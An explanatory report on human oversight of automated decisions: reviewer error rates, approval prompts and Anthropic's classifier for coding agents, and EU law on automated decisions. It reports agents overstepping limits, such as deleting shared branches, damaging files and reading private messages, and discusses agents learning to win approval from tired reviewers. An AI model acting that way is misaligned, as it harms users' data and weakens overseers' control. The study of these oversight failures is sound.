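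A second reviewer can help or hurt, depending on who has the power to overturn a result. The next table uses the 10,000 claims from the benefits office and assumes that each caseworker catches half the mistakes, wrongly overturns 2 per cent of correct results, and makes errors independently of her colleagues.

| Who can overturn a result | Mistakes missed | Correct results overturned | Total errors |
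|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| One caseworker | 50 | 198 | 248 |
| Either of two caseworkers | 25 | 392 | 417 |
| Two caseworkers who agree | 75 | 4 | 79 |
| A majority of three | 50 | 12 | 62 |

Requiring agreement removes nearly all the false overrides. The majority rule takes only slightly more work than using two caseworkers, because the third reviews only the claims on which the first two disagree. But if all three see the model's suggestion before deciding, it may lead them to make the same mistakes. Three caseworkers who always agree leave 248 errors, as many as one caseworker alone.

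Another remedy is to warn reviewers when a suggestion looks doubtful. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports on 72 doctors with AI training who evaluated six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained deliberate errors. Half of the doctors were also shown how accurate ChatGPT had been on a standard test. For each recommendation, they saw a traffic-light colour and a score based on the judgements of three other language models. This group scored 7.6 points higher than the doctors who saw only the recommendations.

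Because the doctors got the warnings together, we can't tell which one helped. The traffic light also depends on other models detecting the error, and they may be better at detecting errors that researchers have inserted than ones that language models tend to make themselves.

Dratsch also suggested showing the probability of each output, teaching users how the system reasons and making them feel accountable for their decisions, according to the Radiological Society of North America. The mammography experiment didn't test these suggestions. In a 2024 analysis, Vaccaro and colleagues found that neither explanations nor confidence levels made a significant difference on average. In 2026, they found that explanations were associated with larger gains over people working alone, though this might reflect other differences between the experiments. They also found that combinations did better when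 people and AI handled separate parts of a task.

An office can also plant errors to keep reviewers alert. Airport security does this with software that adds pictures of weapons to X-ray images of real bags. Wolfe and colleagues reported in 2007 that short periods of practice with many targets and immediate feedback helped people find rare targets afterwards. The practice worked largely by making people more willing to say that a target was there, which also tends to produce more false alarms. If planted errors raised the benefits caseworker's detection rate from 50 to 70 per cent but also raised her false override rate from 2 to 3 per cent, the total would rise from 248 errors to 327.

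Planted errors may be more useful for measuring review than for improving it. The office could add 20 claims with known mistakes to a caseworker's files and remove them before they affected anyone. If she caught 12, her estimated detection rate would be 60 per cent, but with so few claims the true rate could plausibly be from 36 to 81 per cent. The estimate would also be too high if the planted mistakes were more obvious than real ones. The office would need to plant correct results as well, to see how many she overturned. If a model is wrong 1 per cent of the time and a caseworker catches half its mistakes, review introduces as many errors as it corrects when she overturns about 0.5 per cent of correct results. The office would need to plant several hundred correct results to distinguish that rate reliably from 2 per cent.

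## Can people supervise AI agents by approving each action?

A programmer at the benefits office's software supplier asks a coding agent to fix a calculator that gets housing benefit wrong for people who share a flat. The agent reads the project's files, changes a formula and needs to run the tests. It stops and shows her a permission prompt with the test command, which she can allow or refuse. She allows it. Two tests fail, the agent edits another file, and a new prompt appears. By lunchtime she may have answered dozens of prompts, nearly all for commands as harmless as the first.

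A routine request can lead to a damaging command. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives examples adapted from the company's incident log for its coding agent, Claude Code. In one, a user asked the agent to "clean up old branches" (separate lines of work on a program). The agent listed the branches on a shared server and tried to delete those that matched a pattern, although the user may have meant only the copies on their own computer.

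### One action among many

A caseworker reviewing a flagged claim makes one decision about one file, but the programmer has to judge each action in light of earlier ones. Deleting a folder is harmless if the agent created it five minutes ago, but disastrous if it holds the only copy of claimants' records. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Let the Agent Do It?* that developers have to assess both what a command would do and whether it fits the task they delegated. The agent waits while the programmer does this, so careful checking delays work she wants finished.

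She also has more chances to miss something. If an agent proposes five harmful actions over several weeks and she has a 90 per cent chance of catching each one, her chance of catching all five is only 59 per cent.

An approval prompt may not contain the information the user needs to judge an action. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) uses the example of `make clean && make`, a common command for deleting old build files and rebuilding a program. The command runs instructions stored elsewhere in the project, and these could also read a password or delete data without any sign in the prompt. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files. Uninformative prompts contributed to 31 of them, and in 80 the user had let actions run without being asked.

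### The planted command

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) describes a test of whether people notice a dangerous prompt among ordinary ones. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Approving it did no damage, because only the text had changed.

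The testers refused the command in 143 cases, or 13.6 per cent. Anthropic's classifier, a model that decides whether to allow or block an agent's actions, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 per cent.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If either the tester or the classifier could stop a command, together they would have stopped 943, or 89.6 per cent, only 0.6 percentage points more than the classifier alone. The testers refused about 5 per cent of the commands that the classifier missed, compared with nearly 15 per cent of those it caught. A second check is most useful when it catches what the first one misses, but the testers tended to miss the same commands as the classifier.

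Testers stopped about 17 per cent of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's rate stayed the same. Approval fatigue, the decline in a reviewer's attention as requests accumulate, is a plausible reason for the fall. But testers missed about 83 per cent early on, before they had much time to tire, so fatigue can't explain most of the misses. Each tester saw only one planted command, so the early and late figures come from different people. Those who had clicked through 50 prompts may have been hastier to begin with, and Anthropic doesn't say whether it chose the command's position at random.

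### How far the result goes

Anthropic was testing its own product. The article doesn't list the commands, so readers can't judge how obvious the danger was. The testers worked in an environment built for the study, and programmers who risked losing their own work might read more carefully.

The comparison also omits how often the testers and the classifier blocked safe commands. A tester who refused every command would have caught all the dangerous ones but finished no work. In Anthropic's earlier test on 10,000 real actions from its employees' sessions, the classifier blocked 0.4 per cent of the harmless ones. There is no matching figure for the testers. The earlier testing also showed that the classifier missed 17 per cent of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. With so few cases, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 9 to 30 per cent, a range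 consistent with the 11 per cent it missed in the later study.

Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. Of the sessions in which users approved actions manually, 6.3 per cent contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 per cent of those with the classifier. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because a model graded the sessions, users chose their own settings, and we don't know how often unflagged sessions of either kind were harmful.

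Nobody appears to have published an independent replication of the 1,053-tester study. The closest experiment is Yan (2026), *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, in which 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an assistant through a simulated day of emails, travel and purchases. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond the assigned tasks, such as reading the user's private messages. People who reviewed each action blocked 59.6 per cent of this overreach and allowed 94.1 per cent of the actions the tasks required.

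This is far better than Anthropic's testers did, but the task was easier. More than a third of the actions were overreach, the prompts described the actions in plain language, and the session took about 11 minutes. Actions counted as overreach also weren't always harmful. For example, most people allowed the assistant to phone the airport and confirm a flight, which they may well have wanted.

A second group in Yan's experiment saw only the actions that a model had referred to them. The model referred all seven cases of overreach, but the participants blocked only 53.9 per cent of them. Referring suspicious actions to a person therefore doesn't guarantee a good decision. A third group set rules in advance for spending, deleting, sending information and reading private data. They blocked only about 40 per cent of the overreach, mostly because they told the assistant to ask each time and then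 said yes.

Developers' own accounts also suggest that many approval prompts get little attention. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 users of coding agents and found that 64 per cent often approved at least one type of action without close review. The figure was similar (61 per cent) among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code. It was higher among people who knew of security or privacy problems with agents (70 per cent) than among those who did not (43 per cent). This difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, so it doesn't seem to arise only because heavier users hear of more problems and approve more freely. The sample was not representative, and people may misremember how carefully they reviewed actions.

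### Would fewer, larger decisions work better?

Claude Code can also present a plan for approval before it starts work. Anthropic reports that users reject 39 per cent of plans but only 3 per cent of individual permission requests. This could mean that people pay more attention to a plan, which they can read as a whole before they have answered dozens of prompts.

But the two rates don't measure how well people catch dangers. If 97 out of 100 commands are safe and wanted, a perfect reviewer will reject three. A plan gives her more to disagree with, and she may reject a safe one because she prefers another approach. When Wu and colleagues asked developers why they interrupted agents, 65 per cent mentioned a misunderstood task or wrong direction, and 34 per cent mentioned a risky or destructive command. Developers may likewise reject many plans to change the agent's direction rather than to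 avert a danger. To compare plans with prompts as safeguards, researchers would have to plant dangerous steps in both.

A plan also leaves out details. "Tidy up the repository" sounds sensible but leaves the agent to decide which branches to delete. The agent can also change course after the user approves the plan. Mitchell and colleagues cite interviews in which experienced developers treated a plan as a "faithful proxy" for what the agent would do.

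People can also review an agent's work once it is finished. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 36 people who used a coding agent for short programming tasks. In some tasks, the agent's code contained a defect but still passed the automatic checks. The participants fixed 28 of 71 such defects. In 34 of the 43 failures with a confidence rating, they put their confidence that the code met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5.

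They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they didn't. Task difficulty could have affected both time and success, but the result is consistent with larger decisions needing more time. Combining 50 prompts into one review won't help much if the programmer spends only a few seconds on it, as they would on a single prompt.

Reviewing finished work is also too late for some decisions. A reviewer can undo a bad formula after reading it, but she may not be able to restore a deleted database or recall a password that the agent has sent elsewhere. She may not even see these effects in the code. Reviewing more work at once is therefore best suited to changes she can reverse, with a separate check before anything irreversible.

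### A classifier in place of the approver

By default, Claude Code used to require a person's approval before it ran commands or changed files. From 14 August 2026, new sessions on Anthropic's Pro, Max and Team plans started by default in "auto mode", in which a classifier makes most of these decisions. Users who had already chosen a different default kept it unless they accepted an offer to switch. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), auto mode was the default for interactive sessions on every plan by 12 November.

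Anthropic says a quarter of interactive sessions already began with permission checks switched off, and nearly half of active users of the command-line version had created a rule letting some commands run without approval. For these users, the classifier adds a check where there was little or none.

In auto mode, the agent can read and search files freely. It can also edit files inside the project without a check, because the programmer can review and reverse those edits later. Most other actions, including shell commands and requests to websites, go to the classifier. The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that the agent can't persuade the classifier to approve an action. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user said as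 permission. For example, it took a request to "clean up" as permission to overwrite a project's history.

When the classifier blocks an action, the agent usually looks for a safer route or asks the programmer. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking for approval. The programmer may then be taking over from automation she stopped watching an hour earlier, a situation Endsley and Kiris described in 1995.

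For most actions, then, the programmer has moved from being in the loop to being on the loop. She still sets the task, and she has to review the finished code. She can also forbid certain actions in advance, interrupt the agent, or switch back to manual approval. Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to production systems (the ones an organisation's customers or staff rely on).

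In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) agreed that constant confirmation was not going to keep people safe, but pointed out that the classifier had missed 11 per cent of the dangerous commands. He prefers to look for ways of running agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm. This protection doesn't depend on anyone noticing a bad command, but it also prevents agents from doing work that requires such access, such as repairing a payments database.

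### Does supervision wear out the supervisor?

Mitchell and colleagues argue that oversight "degrades the overseer". An agent produces plans, commands and explanations faster than its user can examine them, so she starts to approve them without reading them. She also gets less practice at the work as the agent takes it over, a problem Bainbridge described in earlier automation.

Parts of this argument have direct evidence. Anthropic found that the refusal rate was lower after many prompts. In Wu and colleagues' survey, half of the developers agreed that agents reduced their workload but also rated at least five of ten supervision activities as very or extremely demanding. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed people who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents. As they gained experience, their approval rate rose from 27.9 to 42.4 per cent, and they requested changes half as often.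 The code may have improved over the same period, so this doesn't prove that the reviewers became careless.

Mitchell and colleagues make the stronger claim that supervising agents causes a lasting loss of judgement. They support it with research on other kinds of automation, developers' own accounts, and early evidence of reduced brain connectivity in people who used language models to write essays. None of this evidence comes from following people who supervise agents for months and comparing them with similar people who don't. A programmer who misses a command after 50 prompts may be alert again the next morning, so such a lapse doesn't show a lasting loss of judgement.

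### When an approval becomes a training signal

Careless approvals could also distort the training of an agent's next version, as a tired caseworker's approvals could distort the benefits model. Mitchell and colleagues warn that an agent trained on such approvals might learn to produce confident summaries and simplified plans that tired people approve quickly. Its users would then scrutinise it even less, making their approvals still less reliable. This could happen unintentionally whenever a developer rewards approval rather than careful judgement, much as rewarding users' approval can encourage sycophancy.

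If a developer had used the testers' answers as labels, 910 of the 1,053 would have marked a dangerous command as acceptable. Taking a majority vote would make such errors more common. If three people each refuse a dangerous command 13.6 per cent of the time, independently of one another, a majority will refuse it only about 5 per cent of the time.

Mitchell and colleagues present the full feedback loop as a possibility and have not shown it in a deployed agent. Salerno and colleagues describe Hedwig, a proposed system that uses developers' decisions and feedback to learn when an agent should ask for their input. A smaller version of the loop is easier to imagine here, because such a system might learn to ask a developer less often if she approves everything when she is tired. Salerno and colleagues, who interviewed 18 practitioners and surveyed 115, recommend that tools not treat repeated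 approvals as stable preferences.

Refusals are probably better evidence than approvals, because a person clicking by habit would rarely refuse. But they can be ambiguous too. A programmer who refuses to let the agent delete a folder may object to deleting that folder, or to deleting files at all. Salerno and colleagues suggest letting users say which they mean.

### Remedies

Mitchell and colleagues sort possible remedies into six groups, some for the companies that build agents and others for the organisations that use them.

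| Group | What it could mean for the programmer |
|---|---|
| Strategic friction | She writes down her own view before seeing the agent's, or states what her approval depends on |
| Decision design | The agent asks only about consequential actions and groups related changes for review |
| Behavioural monitoring | Her employer plants known errors and checks whether her reviews are getting shorter |
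| Training and exercises | She regularly programs without the agent |
| Workload and scheduling | She takes breaks and shares long reviews with colleagues |
| Role design | Somebody who doesn't benefit from fast delivery approves risky changes |

Most of these come from research on other kinds of work, and the researchers did not test them together on people supervising agents. The researchers themselves proposed two of the monitoring ideas, which are to track whether users ask for more information when the stakes rise and whether an agent's style changes as users tire. They acknowledge that monitoring is workplace surveillance and that employers could use the data to judge performance. A programmer who knows that her employer times her reviews could also leave the window open while doing something else, which would make her reviews look longer than they were.

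There is a reasonable case for asking people to approve fewer actions. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models a reviewer who tires with each request and finds that sending her more actions can make the system less safe. In Anthropic's figures, a person stops 17 per cent of dangerous commands when fresh and 5 per cent after 50 prompts. If a filter kept her fresh but showed her only three in ten of the dangerous commands, she would stop about 5 per cent of the total, roughly the same as if she were tired and saw them all, and most would get through in both cases.

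Planted errors may not keep people alert for long. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects in tasks immediately after an obvious failure, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. These numbers are small, so the evidence is tentative.

### Three objections

One objection is that the effects are modest and people will adapt, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine gives people results to evaluate, while an agent asks them to authorise actions in a plan already under way. They add that agents are changing faster than research on their users. There is some sign of adaptation, however. Wu and colleagues cite records from millions of Claude Code sessions in which experienced users switched on automatic approval more often but also interrupted the agent more often. These users may have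 learned to watch for trouble instead of answering every prompt, though the records don't show whether they interrupted at the right moments.

Mitchell and colleagues partly agree with those who think better explanations and logs will solve the problem, but argue that explanations can be wrong, can make people trust a system too much, and do nothing about long hours or a reviewer's lack of expertise. A survey by Wu and colleagues offers some evidence that better information helps. Developers who inspected diffs, which show exactly what changed in the code, were less likely to approve four sensitive types of action without close review, though this may only mean that careful people are more likely to inspect diffs. *Shall We Approve?* offers a more direct test, but with automated approvers. Approvers that relied on a command's text blocked both dangerous commands and harmless versions of them.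 Using the effects they observed reduced both harm and false blocking. People might also benefit from seeing the effects.

Finally, Mitchell and colleagues answer the objection that better-aligned models will make human oversight unnecessary. They argue that nobody has demonstrated such models, and that training on human preferences can't reliably produce them if tired people supply the preferences. They would check approvals against independent measures of how carefully people had reviewed the work.

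Anthropic's study supports a more modest version of this objection. An automated check does not have to be perfect to outperform a person who stops one dangerous command in seven. Mitchell and colleagues recommend automated checks only as a supplement to human review, and only for properties that need no judgement. Anthropic's classifier goes further because it must also judge what the user meant to allow. The company's advice to review high-stakes changes personally assumes that a careful person would catch some of what the classifier misses. The testers caught 6 of the 116 commands it missed, but nobody has yet run the same test with rested experts working on systems they know.

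## What does the law require of human review, and who answers when it fails?

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, limits the decisions that an organisation may leave entirely to a machine. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers, the bodies that develop high-risk AI systems or place them on the market, to design those systems so that people can oversee them effectively.

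An organisation can comply with one and still breach the other. The supplier of the benefits office's flagging model might give caseworkers a clear screen, a good manual and a stop button. If the caseworkers then approve every refusal without reading it, the office could still be making automated decisions that Article 22 forbids.

### Decisions that a machine may not take alone

Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Refusing someone housing benefit would clearly have such an effect. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court, treats this right as a prohibition in principle, so it protects claimants even if they don't know about it.

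There are three exceptions. An organisation may fully automate a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. A public benefits office would normally need a law authorising the automation. Under all three exceptions, people must still be able to give their side, contest the decision and have a human intervene.

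Human review can therefore come before or after the decision. If a caseworker is genuinely involved beforehand, the prohibition doesn't apply. If an exception covers the decision, it may be fully automated, and a person reviews the case only if the claimant asks. But PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026) mentions a survey by the Dutch data protection authority in which nearly two in five people did not know they had this right.

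The GDPR doesn't define how much human involvement is enough. According to *Leg het me nog één keer uit* (Metikoš, 2023), European regulators' guidelines rule out merely symbolic intervention and require a reviewer with the authority and competence to change the decision. In 2025 the Dutch data protection authority consulted on draft guidance that, according to PPC Land, would also require reviewers to use their authority when a case warrants it.

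### When the score is already the decision

A lender refused a loan to a German woman, known in court papers as OQ, after the credit agency SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to disclose the data it held on her and to erase some entries she said were wrong. SCHUFA disclosed her score and described its method in broad terms, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

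In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment, the CJEU held that a credit score can fall under Article 22 of the GDPR even if a lender makes the final decision on the loan. The article applies to decisions that are produced by automated processing alone and have a legal or similarly significant effect. The court read "decision" broadly enough to include calculating a credit score. According to the German court that referred the case, banks refused a loan in almost all cases where the score was too low. When a lender "draws strongly" on a score in this way, calculating the score is itself an automated decision.

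The court worried that counting only the bank's refusal as a decision would leave a gap in protection. SCHUFA would not have to explain its score because it had decided nothing, and the bank could not explain a score it had not calculated.

How far this reaches is less clear. The conclusion depends on a finding of fact about how banks behaved, and the court set no threshold (Verfassungsblog, 2023). If the benefits caseworkers refuse 97 of every 100 flagged claims, they may be deferring to the flag, or they may have investigated each claim properly and found that the model was usually right. The refusal rate alone can't distinguish the two, so a court would also have to look at how they worked. The argument about a gap is also weaker when one office both runs the model and makes the decision, since that office can explain the flag itself.

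The CJEU ruled on the subject again in February 2025, in a case involving the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria. After an automated credit check, a mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month. The court held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data, and that a complex formula would not be enough. A company that claims trade secrecy has to give the disputed information to a regulator or court, which weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the customer's interest in an explanation.

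### Uber's two reviewers

The SCHUFA judgment concerned a person who relied on a score. Courts in Amsterdam have had to decide whether people who supposedly checked a machine's findings really did. Uber had closed the accounts of four drivers for alleged fraud. The company said its software used dozens of rules to look for signs of fraud, and that two members of a risk team then examined each case. Under its internal protocols, they also had to consider other facts. According to WageIndicator's *UBER BV / Uber drivers (deactivation of drivers' accounts)*, Uber closed an account only if both employees agreed.

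The lower court accepted this as human involvement in March 2021. Fountain Court Chambers, a set of London barristers, reports that the Amsterdam Court of Appeal overturned that finding on 4 April 2023. According to BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*, the appeal court found that three of the four closures were solely automated. Uber had not shown what the employees contributed, and the court saw no evidence that anyone had contacted these drivers or heard their side.

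WageIndicator's *Uber / Drivers* adds that the team worked in Krakow, and that the court had no examples or figures for cases where a conversation with a driver had decided the outcome. TaxiPoint reports that Uber also failed to make the reviewers' qualifications clear. The court concluded that Uber had not shown the review to be "much more than a purely symbolic act".

The other driver lost on this point because Uber had interviewed the driver before closing the account, which made real human intervention plausible. Article 22 doesn't expressly require an interview, and a reviewer could presumably study a file carefully without speaking to the driver. But an interview leaves evidence that the reviewer was open to another explanation, which two clicks on a screen do not. The benefits office would be in a stronger position if it recorded what each caseworker checked and how often claimants'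 answers led the caseworker to clear a flag.

In the same rulings, the appeal court limited the GDPR right to information about an algorithm's logic to fully automated decisions, which excludes people whose cases get a real human review. Metikoš objects that an algorithm can play a crucial part even when a person decides, and prefers the broader reading of the Austrian regulator, which had granted such a request in 2020. Article 86 of the AI Act has since narrowed this gap. It lets people ask for an explanation of the part that most kinds of high-risk system played in a decision that seriously affects them, whether or not a human made the decision.

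In a later and much larger case, the Dutch authority fined Uber €824,990,000 on 21 August 2026 for making automated decisions about drivers between 2018 and 2022 and telling them too little about those decisions. The investigation began with complaints from 171 French drivers, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. The authority found that Uber's software had temporarily blocked drivers suspected of fraud and drivers with low ratings, and had permanently blocked drivers whose ratings stayed low. In *Automated decisions* (2026), the French regulator CNIL refers to a "complete absence of human intervention".

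Uber disputes part of this. The company said that suspensions for fraud were usually brief and that it had never automated permanent deactivation, according to a Reuters report quoted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Netherlands data protection authority fines Uber EUR825m over automated suspensions and deactivations*. Uber has appealed, and as of 8 October 2026 no court had given a final ruling. Rechtspraak's *Stichting WIE International v Uber BV en Uber Technologies Inc* describes a collective claim by a foundation, WIE International, that Uber also breaches Article 22 when its software sets drivers' pay and allocates rides. Having a person review each of those decisions before it took effect would slow the service considerably, so a win for the foundation would probably force Uber to rely on one of the exceptions.

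### The rule is loosening

The UK has already relaxed its own version of Article 22, which it kept after leaving the EU. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced it with Articles 22A to 22D, which allow organisations to automate most significant decisions if they provide safeguards. Organisations must tell people about the decision and let them comment on it, contest it and obtain human intervention. Stricter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records. The new text defines a solely automated decision as one without "meaningful human involvement", and anyone judging whether there was such involvement must consider how far profiling produced the result.

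The European Commission proposed a similar change in its Digital Omnibus in November 2025. According to PPC Land, the proposal would turn Article 22 from an individual right into a list of conditions for automated decisions. A company could automate a decision even if a person could have made it. The change was still a proposal when the Dutch authority fined Uber. Under either approach, more of the human review would happen after the decision, when a claimant may already have missed a rent payment.

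### Article 14, clause by clause

The AI Act applies its oversight rules to high-risk systems, which include those that public authorities use to assess whether people are eligible for benefits. The first paragraph of Article 14 requires providers to design these systems, including their screens and controls, so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Under the second, the purpose of oversight is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. Providers must consider foreseeable misuse as well as intended use, and especially the risks that remain after they have met the Act's other requirements.

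Under the third paragraph, oversight has to match the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting where people use it. The provider can build measures into the system, specify measures for the deployer (the body that uses the system) to carry out, or both. The provider of the benefits model might build in a button for clearing a flag and instruct the office to have a second caseworker check every refusal.

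The fourth paragraph lists what the provider must enable the reviewer to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate.

| Ability in Article 14(4) | What it could mean for the benefits caseworker |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for faults | She knows that the model handles irregular incomes badly, and can see if the number of flags suddenly doubles |
| Remain aware of automation bias | Her training and her screen remind her that a flag may be wrong |
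| Interpret the output correctly | She knows whether a score of 70 means a 70 per cent chance of an irregularity or only a high rank |
| Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | She can clear a flag and restore a payment |
| Intervene or stop the system so that it halts in a safe state | She can switch off the flags while payments continue |

These five abilities are fairly close to the knowledge and causal power in Sterz and colleagues' account of effective oversight. The list does less to ensure that reviewers will use them. The trial with AI-trained doctors in Pakistan suggests that knowing about automation bias does not make people immune to it. Article 14 also doesn't set a share of errors that reviewers have to catch, so a provider could supply all five abilities without anyone finding out how often caseworkers notice a wrong flag.

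The last paragraph sets a rule for remote biometric identification, such as a camera system that compares faces in a railway station with a watchlist. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The rule doesn't cover systems that only confirm a person's claimed identity, such as a face scan that unlocks a door.

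Requiring two people to agree should prevent many false matches from leading to a wrongful stop. But both start from the match the system proposes, so they may make the same mistake. EU or national law can also waive the rule for policing, migration, border control and asylum if lawmakers consider it disproportionate. In these areas, a false match can deprive someone of their liberty.

### The deployer's part, and the new dates

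Once the office has bought the system, Article 26 requires it to follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Support may be the most useful of these requirements, because a caseworker who has 15 seconds per file, or whose manager punishes overrides, arguably lacks it. However, the article sets no minimum time or staffing level.

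The office also has to monitor the system, make sure any input data it controls are relevant and sufficiently representative, and keep the automatic logs under its control for at least six months. If it has reason to think the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities. It has to tell claimants that it is using a high-risk system to make, or help make, decisions about them. Employers must tell workers and their representatives before introducing such a system at work. Article 27 also requires some deployers to assess the system's effects on fundamental rights.

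Companies that breach these duties risk fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Each member state decides to what extent its public bodies can be fined.

Articles 14 and 26 were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation that entered into force on 27 July postponed them.

| Date | Systems covered |
|---|---|
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk uses listed in Annex III, including biometrics, education, employment, credit scoring, public benefits, policing, migration and the courts |
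| 2 August 2028 | AI in products that already need safety checks under the EU laws listed in Annex I, such as lifts and medical devices |

The delay was partly because the technical standards were late. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC have been preparing a standard that covers logging, transparency and human oversight. Once the Commission has published a reference to such a standard, the law presumes that a provider who follows it meets the requirements it covers. Until then, providers have to work out for themselves much of what "effectively overseen" means.

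### Green's objection

Ben Green, who studies algorithms and public policy at the University of Michigan, thinks rules like these can make matters worse. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies from around the world. Some restricted solely automated decisions, some stressed that officials kept their discretion, and others required human involvement to be meaningful. He argues that all three approaches assume people can supervise algorithms, although the evidence suggests they mostly can't.

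He also objects that the assumption can be used to justify faulty systems. A city that would hesitate to let a biased model decide who gets help may be willing to buy it if a caseworker has the final say. But her review doesn't make the system safe if she can't reliably spot the bias. The city and the supplier can also blame her when something goes wrong.

The Harm Assessment Risk Tool used by police in Durham shows how hard it is to tell what difference formal discretion makes in practice. The tool classified suspects as having a low, moderate or high risk of reoffending. A moderate score could make a suspect eligible for Checkpoint, a rehabilitation programme that offered an alternative to prosecution. Officers could disagree with the scores, but observers quoted by the EDPS found that the scores "guided decisions" about who was charged and who entered the programme.

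Developers had deliberately tuned the tool to overestimate risk because they thought missing a dangerous person was worse than labelling a harmless one dangerous. An officer who usually followed the score would have reproduced that choice, probably without realising it, but the official record would still show the decision as the officer's. The EDPS mentions the term "quasi-automation" for such arrangements, and recommends that organisations whose staff rely heavily on a system's suggestions treat the system as though it were operating by itself.

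This is practical advice and has no legal force. Article 22 wouldn't have settled the Durham case either, because police work falls under separate data protection rules, which have their own limits on automated decisions. The police could have found out how far officers deferred to the tool, rather than simply agreeing with it, by asking them to record their own view before they saw the score.

Green would have required that sort of test before the launch. Under his proposal, which he calls institutional oversight, an agency must first justify using an algorithm for the decision at all and produce evidence that its staff can carry out the oversight it promises. The public or its representatives then review the justification and evidence, and the agency can adopt the system only if they approve.

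For this to work, the reviewing body needs the power to refuse. In 2020 the English exams regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to standardise grades, and about 40 per cent of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. The EDPS notes that Ofqual's external advisory group had no power to change how the algorithm was used. Amsterdam came closer to Green's model when it piloted Smart Check, found bias and abandoned the system.

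Green's proposal has drawbacks. A small council may not have enough cases or expertise to run a convincing trial, and a result from a three-month pilot may not hold once the novelty has worn off. Demanding proof for every new system could also keep existing human decision-making in place even though nobody has tested it. Still, the proposal puts the burden of proof on the organisation that wants to use the system, which is also the one that can collect the evidence.

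### Other reasons to have a person there

Reviewers may be worth having even if they catch few errors. In *Humans in the Loop* (2023), Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price list several jobs a person can do in an automated system besides correcting mistakes, including giving reasons for a decision, showing respect for the individual it affects, and taking responsibility for it. Someone who loses her home over a benefits decision may reasonably want to explain herself to a person who can understand what losing a home means.

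Contesting a decision is different again, because the claimant looks for the mistake. She may know that the income on her file belongs to her brother, which even a vigilant caseworker could not have discovered. Ji (2026), in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, argues that debates about oversight focus too much on the professional who uses the system, and that it matters just as much whether the person subject to the decision has a chance to understand and question it.

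These are good reasons to involve a person, but they support only certain kinds of review. A claimant gains no dignity from an official who clicks "approve" without reading her name. She needs someone who will listen and can change the result; an interview likewise persuaded the Amsterdam court. Even a respectful hearing can end in the wrong decision, so Green's test remains the better one when a government defends a system by saying that its staff will catch the errors.

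### Who takes the blame

In a 2019 paper, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish described a "moral crumple zone", in which a human operator takes the blame for a failure and so protects the reputation of the technology and the company behind it. The term refers to the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. The operator is usually the person nearest to the accident, and often had only limited control over the system that failed.

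The best-known example is from Tempe, Arizona, where an Uber self-driving test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across the road on the night of 18 March 2018. Rafaela Vasquez was in the driver's seat, and her job was to watch the road and take over if necessary.

The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the car's sensors had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software classified her as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object at different times, and each change disrupted its prediction of her path. Its designers had not accounted for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. When the software did detect an emergency, it waited one second before responding, a delay built in to prevent false alarms. Uber had also disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking while the computer was driving, and had cut the number of operators in each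 car from two to one.

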